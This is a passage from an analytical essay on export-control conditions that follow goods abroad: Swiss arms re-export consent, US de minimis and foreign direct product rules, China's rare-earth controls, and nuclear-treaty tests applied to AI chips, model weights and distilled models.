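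Germany had the Swiss-made Gepard ammunition in its own stores, and Switzerland could not have stopped Germany from shipping it to Ukraine. Germany still respected Switzerland's refusal to allow the transfer, and the German company Rheinmetall set up a new production line for Gepard ammunition in Germany. Switzerland's right of consent covered only the Swiss-made rounds, so it could not keep the same kind of ammunition from Ukraine once Germany had another source.

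Switzerland learned of the proposed transfers without inspectors, because its partners asked for permission. Germany had good reasons to keep its promise, one being that it exports arms itself and wanted its buyers to respect its conditions. The Iranian and Afghan holders had no such relationship with the United States to protect.

#### The buyers' objection

Governments buy ammunition for emergencies, but if the supplier can veto transfers during a war, the buyer cannot be sure of being able to help an ally. Switzerland's European partners warned that they might stop buying Swiss weapons if they could not pass them on in a crisis or if Switzerland blocked spare parts, according to Fakti.bg's *Switzerland approves freer arms exports*.

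In response, Germany excluded Swiss companies from some defence tenders, and Denmark and the Netherlands suspended orders, according to Sözcü's *Avrupa'da dengeleri değiştirecek karar* and An ninh Thủ đô's *Thụy Sĩ bỏ phiếu nới lỏng xuất khẩu vũ khí*. Swiss arms exports fell sharply in 2023 and 2024, which Sega attributes to countries avoiding Swiss weapons. Exports then rose by 43 per cent in 2025, to 948.2 million Swiss francs, and Germany was the largest customer. The rise came before the new export rules had passed their referendum, so strict consent rights had not permanently driven buyers away. But annual totals can reflect a few large contracts, and a buyer's decision today to design Swiss parts out of a future weapon may not affect exports for years.

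The objection is strongest for goods that a buyer can get elsewhere. The supplier also faces a dilemma, because a consent right it would never use to refuse a transfer gives it no control, while each refusal gives customers a reason to find another source. Switzerland found it particularly difficult to make exceptions because its neutrality rules required it to treat Russia and Ukraine equally, even though its partners saw Russia as the aggressor and Ukraine as the victim.

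#### The change to Swiss law

The Swiss parliament voted to relax the country's arms export law on 19 December 2025, and opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum. The Los Angeles Times' *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* (2026) reported that nearly 55 per cent of voters approved the change on 29 November 2026. Under the change, 36 mostly Western countries will no longer have to promise in every case that they won't pass on Swiss equipment. Supporters argued that the old rules weakened Switzerland's defence industry. Opponents feared that Swiss weapons would more easily reach extremists and lawless states.

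The Swiss government kept the power to demand a promise not to re-export weapons when foreign policy, security or neutrality requires it. It may do so if a partner seems likely to forward the weapons to Ukraine, which still cannot receive Swiss weapons directly or through another country. The reform therefore makes routine trade easier but leaves partners uncertain about the situation that caused the dispute.

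Reports differ on what the new law means for equipment that partners already hold. Sega says it allows buyers to resell this equipment without Swiss permission. Sözcü reports that Switzerland's economic secretariat, which handles arms export licences, considers existing commitments still binding. If the secretariat is right, Germany still needs permission to pass on the ammunition it bought under the old rules, though it might be able to buy the next batch without promising to seek permission.

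## Re-export rules that follow goods abroad

Germany needed Switzerland's permission to pass on the Gepard ammunition because it had promised to ask. The United States also requires foreign companies to get its permission for some re-exports, even if they never promised to ask and their governments never agreed to the requirement. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, including those with military uses. If a Malaysian company buys an American-made server from a dealer in Thailand, it may need a licence from BIS to sell the server to a customer in China, even if it has never dealt with anyone in the United States.

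BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, gives three main ways an item abroad can be "subject to the EAR". The item may be of US origin, contain more than a threshold share of controlled US content, or have been made with certain US technology, software or equipment. Whether such an item needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. Weapons that the Pentagon sells to foreign governments are outside the EAR because the Arms Export Control Act covers them. Technology and most software published without restriction are also outside the EAR.

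### American goods and American parts

The regulations cover "all U.S. origin items wherever located", with no limit on time or on the number of resales. A machine tool that left Ohio for Germany in 1995 is still subject to them when its third owner sells it to a buyer in India.

BIS can also impose new licence requirements on goods already abroad by amending its own regulations, whereas the United States needed its partners' consent to put new terms on nuclear material they already held. BIS did this in November 2026 with a rule on AI chips in foreign data centres. If a data centre starts using its chips for a prohibited purpose, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs authorisation, even though the chips have not moved. This applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026),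 and it can apply to chips already installed, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

A unilateral condition is vulnerable because it depends on the supplier's own law. The law firm WilmerHale questions whether Congress has authorized BIS to impose every part of the November rule. BIS had supported a bill, which has not passed, to extend its powers to remote access, and this suggests that it once thought it needed the legislation.

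#### The de minimis calculation

A foreign company that puts American parts into its own product may also need a licence from BIS. The de minimis rule exempts products with only a small share of controlled US content:

US content (%) = value of controlled US-origin content ÷ total value of the foreign-made product × 100

Suppose a foreign company builds a $10 million computer system that contains $1.2 million of controlled American parts, making its US content 12 per cent. For most destinations the threshold is 25 per cent, so the company can export the system without regard to the EAR. For the most heavily embargoed countries, such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba, the threshold is 10 per cent, so the same system would be subject to the EAR. A product exactly at the threshold is exempt.

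"Controlled" content generally means American items that would themselves need a licence for the product's final destination, according to BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*. The controlled percentage can therefore change without any change to the product. ArentFox Schiff's *De minimis Calculations* gives the example of a simple American chip inside a Chinese-made product bound for Russia. The chip began to count when the United States required licences to send such chips to Russia. If the $10 million system came from a Chinese factory and contained another $1.8 million of these chips, its controlled content for Russia would be $3 million, or 30 per cent, which is above even the 25 per cent threshold.

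The exporter has to do this calculation itself. BIS doesn't inspect the product first, so it relies on the foreign company to value the parts honestly and know where the product will end up.

For some products any amount of controlled US content is enough:

| Foreign-made product | Destination | US content allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Most products | Most countries | Up to 25% |
| Most products | The most heavily embargoed countries | Up to 10% |
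| Products with controlled American military parts | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China | None |
| High-performance computers with certain American chips | A longer list of restricted countries, including China | None |
| Certain chipmaking equipment with an American chip inside | Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau, with some exemptions | None |
| Systems with advanced AI chips | Data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to companies based in those countries or Macau | None |

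The last row comes from the November 2026 rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters cannot use the de minimis exemption if they have reason to know that a system will go to such a data centre. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) estimates that the rule applies once the computing power reaches that of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

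The United States has sometimes offered to drop its claim in return for similar controls by an ally. The regulations set a zero threshold for certain lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, if they are bound for a plant making advanced chips. This threshold does not apply if the exporting country has put the machines on its own control list. Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024. An ally's own licensing system benefits the United States because the ally's customs officers enforce it.

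A percentage threshold also gives manufacturers a reason to replace American parts. The company with the $10 million system could fall below the 10 per cent threshold by buying just over $200,000 of components elsewhere.

### Products made with American technology

The case of Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, showed the limits of the de minimis rule. In May 2019 BIS put Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive items subject to the EAR. Huawei designed many of its own chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, made them. The chips contained little or no American content, so TSMC could continue to supply them. But TSMC made them with American equipment, and in 2020 BIS extended its controls to the chips on that basis.

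Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item can be subject to the EAR even if it contains no American parts and has never been to the United States. The name covers several rules, each with two tests.

The product test concerns how the item was made. An item passes if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, meaning the immediate product of using that technology or software. It also passes if the plant that made it, or a "major component" of that plant, is itself such a direct product. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. The other test concerns the item's destination, its intended use or the parties to the transaction. The item is subject to the EAR only if it passes both tests.

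A chip that TSMC made for Huawei met the product test because TSMC needed American machines to make it, and it met the other test because Huawei was the customer. The May 2020 rule applied to chips that Huawei had designed. In August BIS extended it to other makers' chips if Huawei was a party to the transaction, which stopped Huawei from buying standard chips instead. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

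BIS has since used the same method on other buyers and products:

| Rule | Introduced | Foreign-made items | Destination, user or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footnote 1 (Huawei) | 2020 | Products of listed US electronics, computing and telecoms technology | Huawei and its listed affiliates |
| Advanced computing | October 2022 | Advanced AI chips and computers that contain them | China at first, later more countries |
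| Supercomputer | October 2022 | Products of much the same US technology | Supercomputers in China or Macau |
| Footnote 4 | October 2022 | As for Huawei, with encryption technology added | Other marked companies on the Entity List |
| Chipmaking equipment | December 2024 | The more sensitive equipment | Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau, with exemptions |
| Footnote 5 | December 2024 | Most other chipmaking equipment | Marked companies, and plants in those countries that make advanced chips |

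Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls* (2022) describes the October 2022 rules as unusual because the United States acted alone and aimed them at one country. The rules also left gaps for companies to exploit. A year later BIS extended the licence requirements to 43 countries to stop shipments to China through third countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended the advanced computing rule worldwide and added a control on model weights. BIS rescinded that rule in November 2026, removed the control on weights and replaced the worldwide licence requirement for chips with narrower ones.

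The December 2024 rules also cover foreign equipment that merely contains a chip made with American technology. BIS tells exporters to presume that chipmaking equipment contains one. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concludes that the rules could apply to almost every chipmaking machine in the world.

Under the foreign direct product rule, one essential American machine can bring a chip plant's entire output within the product test. The rule has no equivalent of the proportional accounting used for uranium. It is closer to the treatment of Urenco's enrichment plant in New Mexico, whose whole output is obligated. But the United States accepted that obligation by treaty, and no treaty between Taiwan and the United States made TSMC's chips subject to American law.

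In May 2025 BIS applied the same reasoning to chips that Chinese companies had designed and made. It warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" the EAR, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), because their production had probably used American technology without the necessary licence. On this reading, a company could break American law by using a Chinese chip inside China. BIS is unlikely to be able to enforce this against a company with no business abroad, but the warning matters to a bank or cloud provider that also operates in the United States.

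### Whether goods have a nationality

International law generally allows a state to regulate conduct on its territory and the conduct of its nationals abroad. States also claim authority over some foreign conduct that threatens their security or has substantial effects at home. The United States could not easily use any of these grounds to regulate a French company's sale of French-made equipment to the Soviet Union. In the pipeline dispute of 1982, the European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, denying that American technology inside the equipment could give the United States jurisdiction.

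That September, the district court in The Hague considered the same American controls. Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, had agreed to supply a French buyer with geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, for delivery to the Soviet Union. It then refused to deliver, citing the American ban. The court ordered Sensor to deliver the geophones or pay 10,000 guilders a day.

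The court held that Sensor was a Dutch company because it was formed under Dutch law, regardless of who owned its shares. It also found that the sale did not threaten American security or affect the United States in a way that would justify applying the ban. The judgment is strong authority against regulating foreign subsidiaries through their parent companies, but weaker authority against controls on American goods, because the decision depended on who owned Sensor and not on where the geophones came from.

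President Reagan lifted the pipeline controls on 13 November 1982, less than five months after extending them. He attributed this to an understanding with allies on stricter trade policy towards the Soviet Union, although France said it was not a party to one. The United States gave up these controls but kept its general claim over American goods and technology abroad. The foreign direct product rules go further than that claim did in 1982.

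The American claim rested partly on the ownership of subsidiaries and partly on resale clauses in licence contracts. The broader argument for it is that a country may refuse to sell its technology, so it may also sell it on the condition that buyers do not use it to help an adversary. A company that dislikes the condition can buy its equipment elsewhere.

This argument is convincing when the buyer knew the condition at the time of purchase, but much less so when the supplier added it later. When TSMC equipped its older plants, it could not have known that the United States would someday use those machines to decide whether TSMC could serve Huawei. It also could not realistically replace the machines, because a few American, Dutch and Japanese companies make most of the equipment an advanced chip plant needs. No international court has settled the question, but most companies comply anyway.

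### Blocking laws

A government that rejects another country's claim to regulate its companies can pass a blocking law, which forbids them to obey that country. Britain used one in 1982 to direct four companies not to comply with the pipeline controls. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors. Dresser France obeyed, and the United States cut it off from American goods. According to BIS, complying with the EAR does not excuse a company from its duties under foreign law, so the EAR do not prevent such conflicts.

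The European Union adopted its own blocking regulation in 1996. It forbids EU companies to comply with the American laws on an attached list, bars EU courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue to recover losses the laws cause. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests. The list covers American sanctions, chiefly on Cuba and Iran, and does not include the chip rules. A Dutch toolmaker that refuses a Chinese order because of the foreign direct product rule therefore does not violate the blocking regulation.

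A blocking law works only if the company fears its own government more than losing American business. In 2018 the EU added the renewed American sanctions on Iran to the list of measures covered by its blocking law, but the French oil company Total still gave up its gas project in Iran. Such a law can give a company with few American interests a legal reason to continue trading, but it does much less for one that needs American banks or customers.

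China's commerce ministry issued its own blocking rules in January 2021. In 2025 it went further and adopted controls that resembled the American ones.

### China's version of the rules

On 9 October 2025 China announced export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, guidance systems and chips. One provision required companies outside China to get a licence from the Chinese commerce ministry before exporting certain foreign-made products. According to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025), it covered products with more than 0.1 per cent Chinese rare-earth content and products made with Chinese technology for extracting or processing rare earths. The provision thus combined a de minimis rule with a version of the foreign direct product rule.

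The Chinese threshold was far lower. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) describes it as a share of the item's value, so a $10 million system would need a Chinese licence if it contained more than $10,000 of the controlled materials. Under the general American rule, the same system could contain up to $2.5 million of controlled US content without a US licence. The Chinese provision also barred licences for military users, so it could have stopped a European arms manufacturer from supplying its own government with a missile that contained a Chinese magnet.

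The United States could not easily argue that such a rule was unlawful in principle. President Trump instead threatened China with a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. After he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, China suspended the October measures until 10 November 2026.

On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls to 10 January 2027 (Reuters, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The original suspension did not cover the licence requirements China imposed on seven rare earths in April 2025. China has separately suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that suspension now runs until 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that China had not dismantled its control system and still prohibited exports to the American military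 (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

In exchange, the United States has suspended its Affiliates Rule, which would extend Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. The National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) explains that listed parties' stakes are added together, so the rule would cover a company owned 30 per cent by one listed party and 20 per cent by another. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that this suspension also ends on 10 January and that BIS can bring the rule back without further notice.

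The exchange shows that a condition that needs no treaty may be less stable than one written into a treaty. Either government can impose these rules or trade them away without the holders' consent, so a company that signs a ten-year supply contract cannot know which of the two sets of rules will apply to it in the spring.

### Enforcement against foreign companies

BIS usually has no record of a sale between two foreign companies, so it learns of violations through customs seizures, informants, intelligence reports or companies' own disclosures. It therefore makes suppliers responsible for checking their customers. "Knowledge" under the regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so a company cannot avoid liability by not asking.

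American law allows prison sentences of up to 20 years for wilful violations, and civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than seven million drives without a licence. BIS treated the drives, which Seagate had made abroad, as subject to the Huawei rule. Seagate could not ignore the fine because it has large operations in the United States.

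BIS relies on cutting off supplies to act against a company with no American assets. It can add the company to the Entity List or issue a denial order, which bars the company from dealing in items subject to the EAR and bars others from supplying it with those items. In April 2018 BIS imposed a denial order on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had admitted sending American goods to Iran, because ZTE had made false statements about disciplining the staff involved. Within weeks ZTE had stopped its main operations because it could not get American components. It paid $1 billion and replaced its board to have the order lifted.

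BIS can also press the governments of countries that goods pass through. The Vanguard USA reports that under the November 2026 rule, the Commerce Department may respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations when a country tolerates evasion.

ZTE gave in because it needed American parts and could get them back. Huawei could not expect to regain access, and it spent heavily on replacing foreign suppliers. Its revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone business. In August 2023 it released a phone whose main processor was made in China by SMIC, a company already on the Entity List. The controls had done serious damage, but threatening to list Huawei a second time would achieve nothing. As Huawei makes or buys more of its parts in China, the United States has less to withhold.

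The same is happening with AI chips. By November 2025 Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to almost nothing, according to Tom's Hardware. American controls caused part of that fall, but China had also banned its largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, so a threat to withhold them has little force.

The foreign direct product rule slows this loss of leverage because it also works through the recipient's suppliers. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei because TSMC itself needed American machines and customers. The United States can therefore keep some control as long as the recipient's important suppliers depend on American technology, even if the recipient no longer does. To escape this control, China would have to replace the whole chain of suppliers behind an advanced chip, including the makers of lithography machines, which is far harder than replacing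 one American component. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* describes an "independent and controllable" chip industry as China's aim.

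## Conditions on products made with supplied items

American export rules can apply to a Taiwanese chip because American equipment helped make it. If a French company then trains an AI model on that chip, the same reasoning could apply to the model, and perhaps to other models made from it. Nuclear suppliers have used several tests to decide how far a condition on an item extends to products made with it. The tests differ in what they cover and in what a supplier would have to prove in a dispute.

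### From equipment to material

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act covers special nuclear material "used in or produced through the use of" supplied equipment or material. If a country loads its own enriched uranium into an American reactor, the safeguards guarantee applies both to the fuel, because it is used in the reactor, and to the plutonium that the reactor produces.

Some requirements in the U.S. Code cover both material produced with supplied items and material used in them, but the peaceful-use guarantee and the American right of return leave out material that was only used in them. If a country ran its own uranium fuel in a supplied reactor and then conducted a nuclear test, the United States could demand the plutonium produced in the reactor, but the statute gives it no claim to the uranium left in the fuel.

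This test requires the supplier to show that the material physically went through the equipment or came out of it. Operating records and fuel measurements can usually establish this. The wording sets no minimum share, and accountants divide mixed material in proportion to its sources.

### From know-how to plants

A country that has learned how to build an enrichment plant can build another without importing anything. Paragraph (9) of Section 123(a) therefore covers plants and material that a partner produces through the use of "sensitive nuclear technology", which is mainly unpublished information about enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water production. It can cover a plant that has no American parts. But the supplier has to prove that the plant's builders used its information, and the builders may say they worked out the design themselves or got it from someone else.

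The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has a separate set of guidelines for goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, such as precision machine tools. Under an older edition of these *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology*, the supplier should obtain the buyer's promise that neither the item nor "any replica thereof" will go into nuclear explosives or unsafeguarded nuclear plants. If the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines, the supplier should also obtain a promise that nobody will send the item or a replica to a third country without the supplier's consent.

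The guidelines explain two of their other terms but not "replica". Ordinarily, the word means a copy of the supplied item, so the supplier would have to show that the alleged copy and the original are alike and that the maker had access to the original. The parts a machine tool cuts are not replicas of the tool. A buyer would break its promise by using the tool to make centrifuges for an unsafeguarded plant, but the wording doesn't clearly cover parts that the buyer made for a permitted purpose and diverted later.

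### The twenty-year presumption

The NSG's first guidelines, published in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978), largely avoided having to prove that a builder had used supplied know-how. A country that received an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant, or the technology for one, had to accept safeguards on any plant "of the same type" that it built during an agreed period. Two plants were of the same type if they used the same basic process, such as gas centrifuges.

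The period had to last at least 20 years from the day the supplied plant, or the first plant built after the technology transfer, began operating. During that time there was a "conclusive presumption" that any plant of the same type used the supplier's technology. Suppose the period was 20 years and a supplied centrifuge plant opened in 1985. A second centrifuge plant that opened in 2004 would need safeguards even if local engineers had designed it without help, and those safeguards would continue after the period ended. A plant that opened in 2006 would need them only if the recipient, or the supplier in consultation with the recipient, identified it as using the transferred technology. The presumption would never apply to a plant that enriched uranium by a different process.

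The supplier therefore had to prove only what process a plant used and when it opened. This disadvantaged recipients, who could not escape the condition by showing that their work was independent. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland, all suppliers, told the IAEA that they lacked the laws to apply the technology provisions in full.

The main text of the IAEA's 2016 edition no longer contains this undertaking. The likely reason is that suppliers had required safeguards on all of a recipient's peaceful nuclear material since 1992, so a separate promise about similar plants added little while the recipient stayed in the NPT. The promise would have added much more if the recipient left. The current fall-back assurance covers items "produced or used in connection with" the supplier's transfers, so the supplier would again have to prove a connection.

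The rule on retransfer still contains the phrase "of the same type". A recipient needs the supplier's consent before passing on an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant of the same type as a supplied one, but only if the recipient derived the plant from the supplied items.

| Test | What it covers | What the supplier must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Use of supplied equipment | Nuclear material used in it or made with it | The material's physical history |
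| Use of supplied technology | Plants and material made with it | That the builders used the information |
| Replica | Copies of the supplied item | Likeness and copying |
| Same type (1978) | Similar plants that open within at least 20 years | The process and the opening date |

### The American rule on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would have imposed the first US export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that the agency chose to control weights because a model's basic design is often public or fairly easy to work out, whereas producing good weights requires a large cluster of advanced chips.

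The rule covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. Training on that scale would take about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips 100 days, if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country. But companies based in the United States or certain partner countries could have stored them in many places abroad without an individual licence if the data centre met security requirements.

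The *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), held in the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies, adapted the foreign direct product rule to cover model weights produced abroad. It treated the place where a developer trained a model like a factory. If controlled chips were a "major component" of that factory, the weights were subject to American law wherever they went. A note extended this to weights later fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose) or quantised (stored at lower numerical precision).

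If a chip was made in Taiwan on an American machine, American law could therefore cover the chip, a model trained on it in France, and a version of that model that a Brazilian company fine-tuned. The rule set no minimum American share at any step.

BIS also recognised that customs officers would not see a model file leave the country. It told cloud providers to treat a request to train a model above the threshold as a warning sign if the customer was based outside the partner countries. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to.

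#### Why open weights were exempt

The Bureau of Industry and Security's general rules do not control published technology, so a developer could have needed a licence to send its model weights to one laboratory in Kenya but not to post them publicly online.

The rule also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open model. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out that this allowed the threshold to rise as developers released larger open models. If a developer released an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer would no longer be controlled.

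The exemption made practical sense because restricting a model achieves little when foreign buyers can download one that is as good. But the number of training operations is an imperfect measure of ability, so a closed model might have been exempt even though it was better than the open one. The condition could also end through the actions of someone other than the supplier or the holder, whereas plutonium from an American reactor remains subject to conditions even if another country starts selling plutonium.

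#### Withdrawal and replacement

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries. BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, but gave no timetable or details (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*). The rule was not formally rescinded until November 2026.

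The measures that followed the withdrawal announcement mainly concern how companies use chips. On the day of the announcement, BIS warned of the possible consequences of letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese AI models. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists a policy statement on chips used to train AI models among the documents issued that day. The November 2026 rule on data centres also controls chip use and remote access to chips. Such a rule can make a training run unlawful, but it does not by itself place a condition on the finished model.

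No company ever had to comply with BIS's control on model weights, so there is no record of how well BIS could have enforced it. BIS stopped defending the control after four months, which shows how quickly a government can abandon a condition of this kind. The product conditions in Section 123, by contrast, have been in American law since 1978.

### One model under five tests

Suppose a company abroad trains a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, 30 per cent of them on supplied American chips and 70 per cent on chips made without any American technology. It then fine-tunes the model using only the second kind of chip.

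Finally, the company trains a smaller model on the fine-tuned model's answers to a large number of questions. This training takes 5 × 10^24 operations and again runs on the other chips. In this technique, called distillation, the smaller model learns to imitate the larger one without receiving any of its weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used distillation in January 2025 to train six smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model.

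The nuclear tests were not written for software, so the first four rows below apply their wording by analogy. The last row applies the AI Diffusion Rule as BIS published it.

| Test | Trained model | Fine-tuned version | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of supplied equipment | Covered, at least in part | Covered, as an altered form of the same weights | Covered only if the condition extends to later generations |
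| Use of supplied technology | Covered only if the supplier also provided training know-how | The same | Covered only if the company used that know-how again |
| Replica | Not covered, since a model is not a copy of a chip | Not covered | Not covered |
| Same type | Covered during the agreed period | Covered | Covered if it counts as the same type |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably not covered |

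#### The 30 per cent share

If the product were enriched uranium, the supplier's conditions would apply to 30 per cent of it. A model cannot be divided this way, because each step of training adjusts weights that earlier steps have already changed, and no group of weights can be attributed to the American chips. The drafters therefore have to choose whether the conditions cover the whole model or none of it.

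If a condition covers any model trained even partly on the supplier's chips, the supplier gains a claim over models that others mostly made. If it covers only models that had more than half their training on those chips, a company can avoid the condition by moving just enough of the training elsewhere.

The AI Diffusion Rule did not set a threshold for the share of training done on American chips. Chips that performed 30 per cent of the training would probably count as a major component. The company might argue that they were not essential to production because it could have finished the run on its other chips. The fact that the American chips performed only 0.6 × 10^26 operations would not help the company, because the threshold applied to the model's total.

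The 70 per cent might also be hard to keep outside American law, since BIS's 2025 warning about Huawei's Ascend chips suggests that the agency's rules can apply even to Chinese chips.

#### The break at distillation

Section 123 covers material produced with items the supplier transferred. In the example, the company used the transferred chips to make a model, then used that model's answers to help make a second one. The second model is therefore the product of a product, and a condition would cover it only with wording like the "subsequent generations" in North Korea's 1977 agreement.

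The result could change if the company generated the answers on American chips, because supplied equipment would then have directly helped make the distilled model, whatever chips the company used to train it. The company could easily avoid this by running the first model on other chips.

The AI Diffusion Rule's note on modified weights mentions fine-tuning and quantisation but not distillation. The distilled model has its own weights, and its training took only a twentieth of the threshold. BIS could have counted the original model's training operations toward the distilled model's total. But a small model trained on ordinary web pages, some of them written by AI, might then have a very large total because of models its developer had never used.

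The replica test would be more useful if the supplier had transferred the model itself. An exact copy of a weights file is plainly a replica, and a fine-tuned copy arguably is. A distilled model may behave much like the original, but its developer has not copied the weights. Proving that one model came from another is a separate technical problem for the supplier.

### Whether a trained model resembles plutonium

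The main argument for treating a model like plutonium is that the product can be more dangerous than the equipment used to make it. If a condition covered only the chips, a recipient could train a model, return the chips and keep the model, which was the supplier's concern. Getting the equipment is also a real obstacle to training at this scale, since few organisations can assemble tens of thousands of advanced chips.

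Critics can reply that chips are only one of a model's many inputs, which also include data, training methods and skilled researchers. Even so, a country may supply the uranium, staff and buildings for an American reactor and still have obligations to the United States over the plutonium. But a model depends more on the other inputs. Two companies with the same chips can produce models of very different quality, while two operators who run the same reactor in the same way will get much the same plutonium. Giving the chip supplier control over the whole result is therefore harder to justify.

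A more serious difference is that the holder of a model can give away copies and keep its own, so an inventory cannot show whether the holder has kept its promise.

A model also provides less evidence of its origin than plutonium does. The mix of isotopes in plutonium reflects the kind of reactor that made it and how long the fuel stayed inside. A model's weights contain no usable record of the chips that computed them. If the developer deletes its logs, the supplier may be able to show only that the developer had enough chips at the right time.

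The comparison therefore supports placing a condition on models, but gives little reason to expect that nuclear methods would enforce it. The supplier has the best chance of establishing the link during training, while the chips, logs and staff are still in one place. It could require the recipient to declare each large model when training ends. Those declarations would at least prevent an argument after an exit about which models the condition covered.

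### Where the chain should stop

In Section 123, Congress attached conditions to material that could be used in a bomb. It put none on the electricity from a supplied reactor, even though electricity is the reactor's main product and would not exist without the supplied equipment. Similar conditions for AI would cover models above some level of ability, but not the text, software and designs that people produce with them.

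A condition on supplied chips could reasonably extend to the weights they helped train and any versions made by altering those weights, but no further. Each altered version starts from the covered file, so the connection is definite even if it is hard to prove. Distillation passes on only a model's answers, which may be ordinary text that many people have already shared. If the duty extended to those answers, it could bind people who had never seen the chips, the weights or the original promise.

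If the conditions stopped there, a recipient could avoid them by distilling a covered model and using the new one. The supplier could require the recipient to promise not to distil covered models without consent. That promise would bind the recipient, but not everyone who later obtained a distilled model. It would also need a survival clause, since the recipient could otherwise wait until after its exit to distil the model.

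A stricter alternative would follow the 1978 presumption. A recipient could agree, when it accepted the chips, that every model it trained in the next three years above a stated level of ability would count as covered. Twenty years would be too long because AI chips lose value quickly. The supplier would not have to trace chips or prove distillation. However, the condition would also cover models the recipient developed independently, so a buyer with another source of chips would have good reason to refuse.

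A short chain also limits how many governments can claim control over the same model. An advanced chip may depend on American design, Dutch lithography, Taiwanese manufacturing and Korean memory. If all four governments claimed control over every model trained on the chip and every model distilled from those models, a French developer might need four permissions to send its model to a customer in Brazil.

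## Conditions attached to exported AI chips

The conditions on exported AI chips today come mostly from the licences and approvals that BIS issues. A Section 123 agreement binds a government, but most promises about chips come from companies, which can close, change owners or stop answering questions.

American law generally keeps individual export licences confidential, so the published rules show the minimum a buyer must accept. A particular licence may add conditions that outsiders never see.

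| Arrangement | Who makes the promise | How long it lasts | Reports and inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved data centres, 2024 to 2026 | The operator | No end date in the signed statement | Records and on-site reviews by US officials |
| H200-class sales to China | The American exporter, partly on its customer's word | No end date in the rule | Customer lists and a test before shipment |
| Data centres under the November 2026 rule | Nobody, but the supplier must notify the recipient | While the rule is in force | The supplier asks about the data centre's customers |
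| Approved buyers in the United Arab Emirates | The Emirati government, in general terms | Until 6 April 2027 for two local companies | Not public in detail |
| Licensed sales to Saudi Arabia's Humain | The company | Not public | Required, but not public in detail |

### What buyers promise

#### Approved data centres

Under its "validated end user" programme, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves a foreign buyer in advance, so suppliers don't need a licence for each shipment. The bureau's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the programme to data centres. When deciding whether to approve a data centre, BIS would consider whether the host government had given assurances about safe and secure use, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2024). An approved operator could move its chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites, Export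 Compliance Daily (2024) reported.

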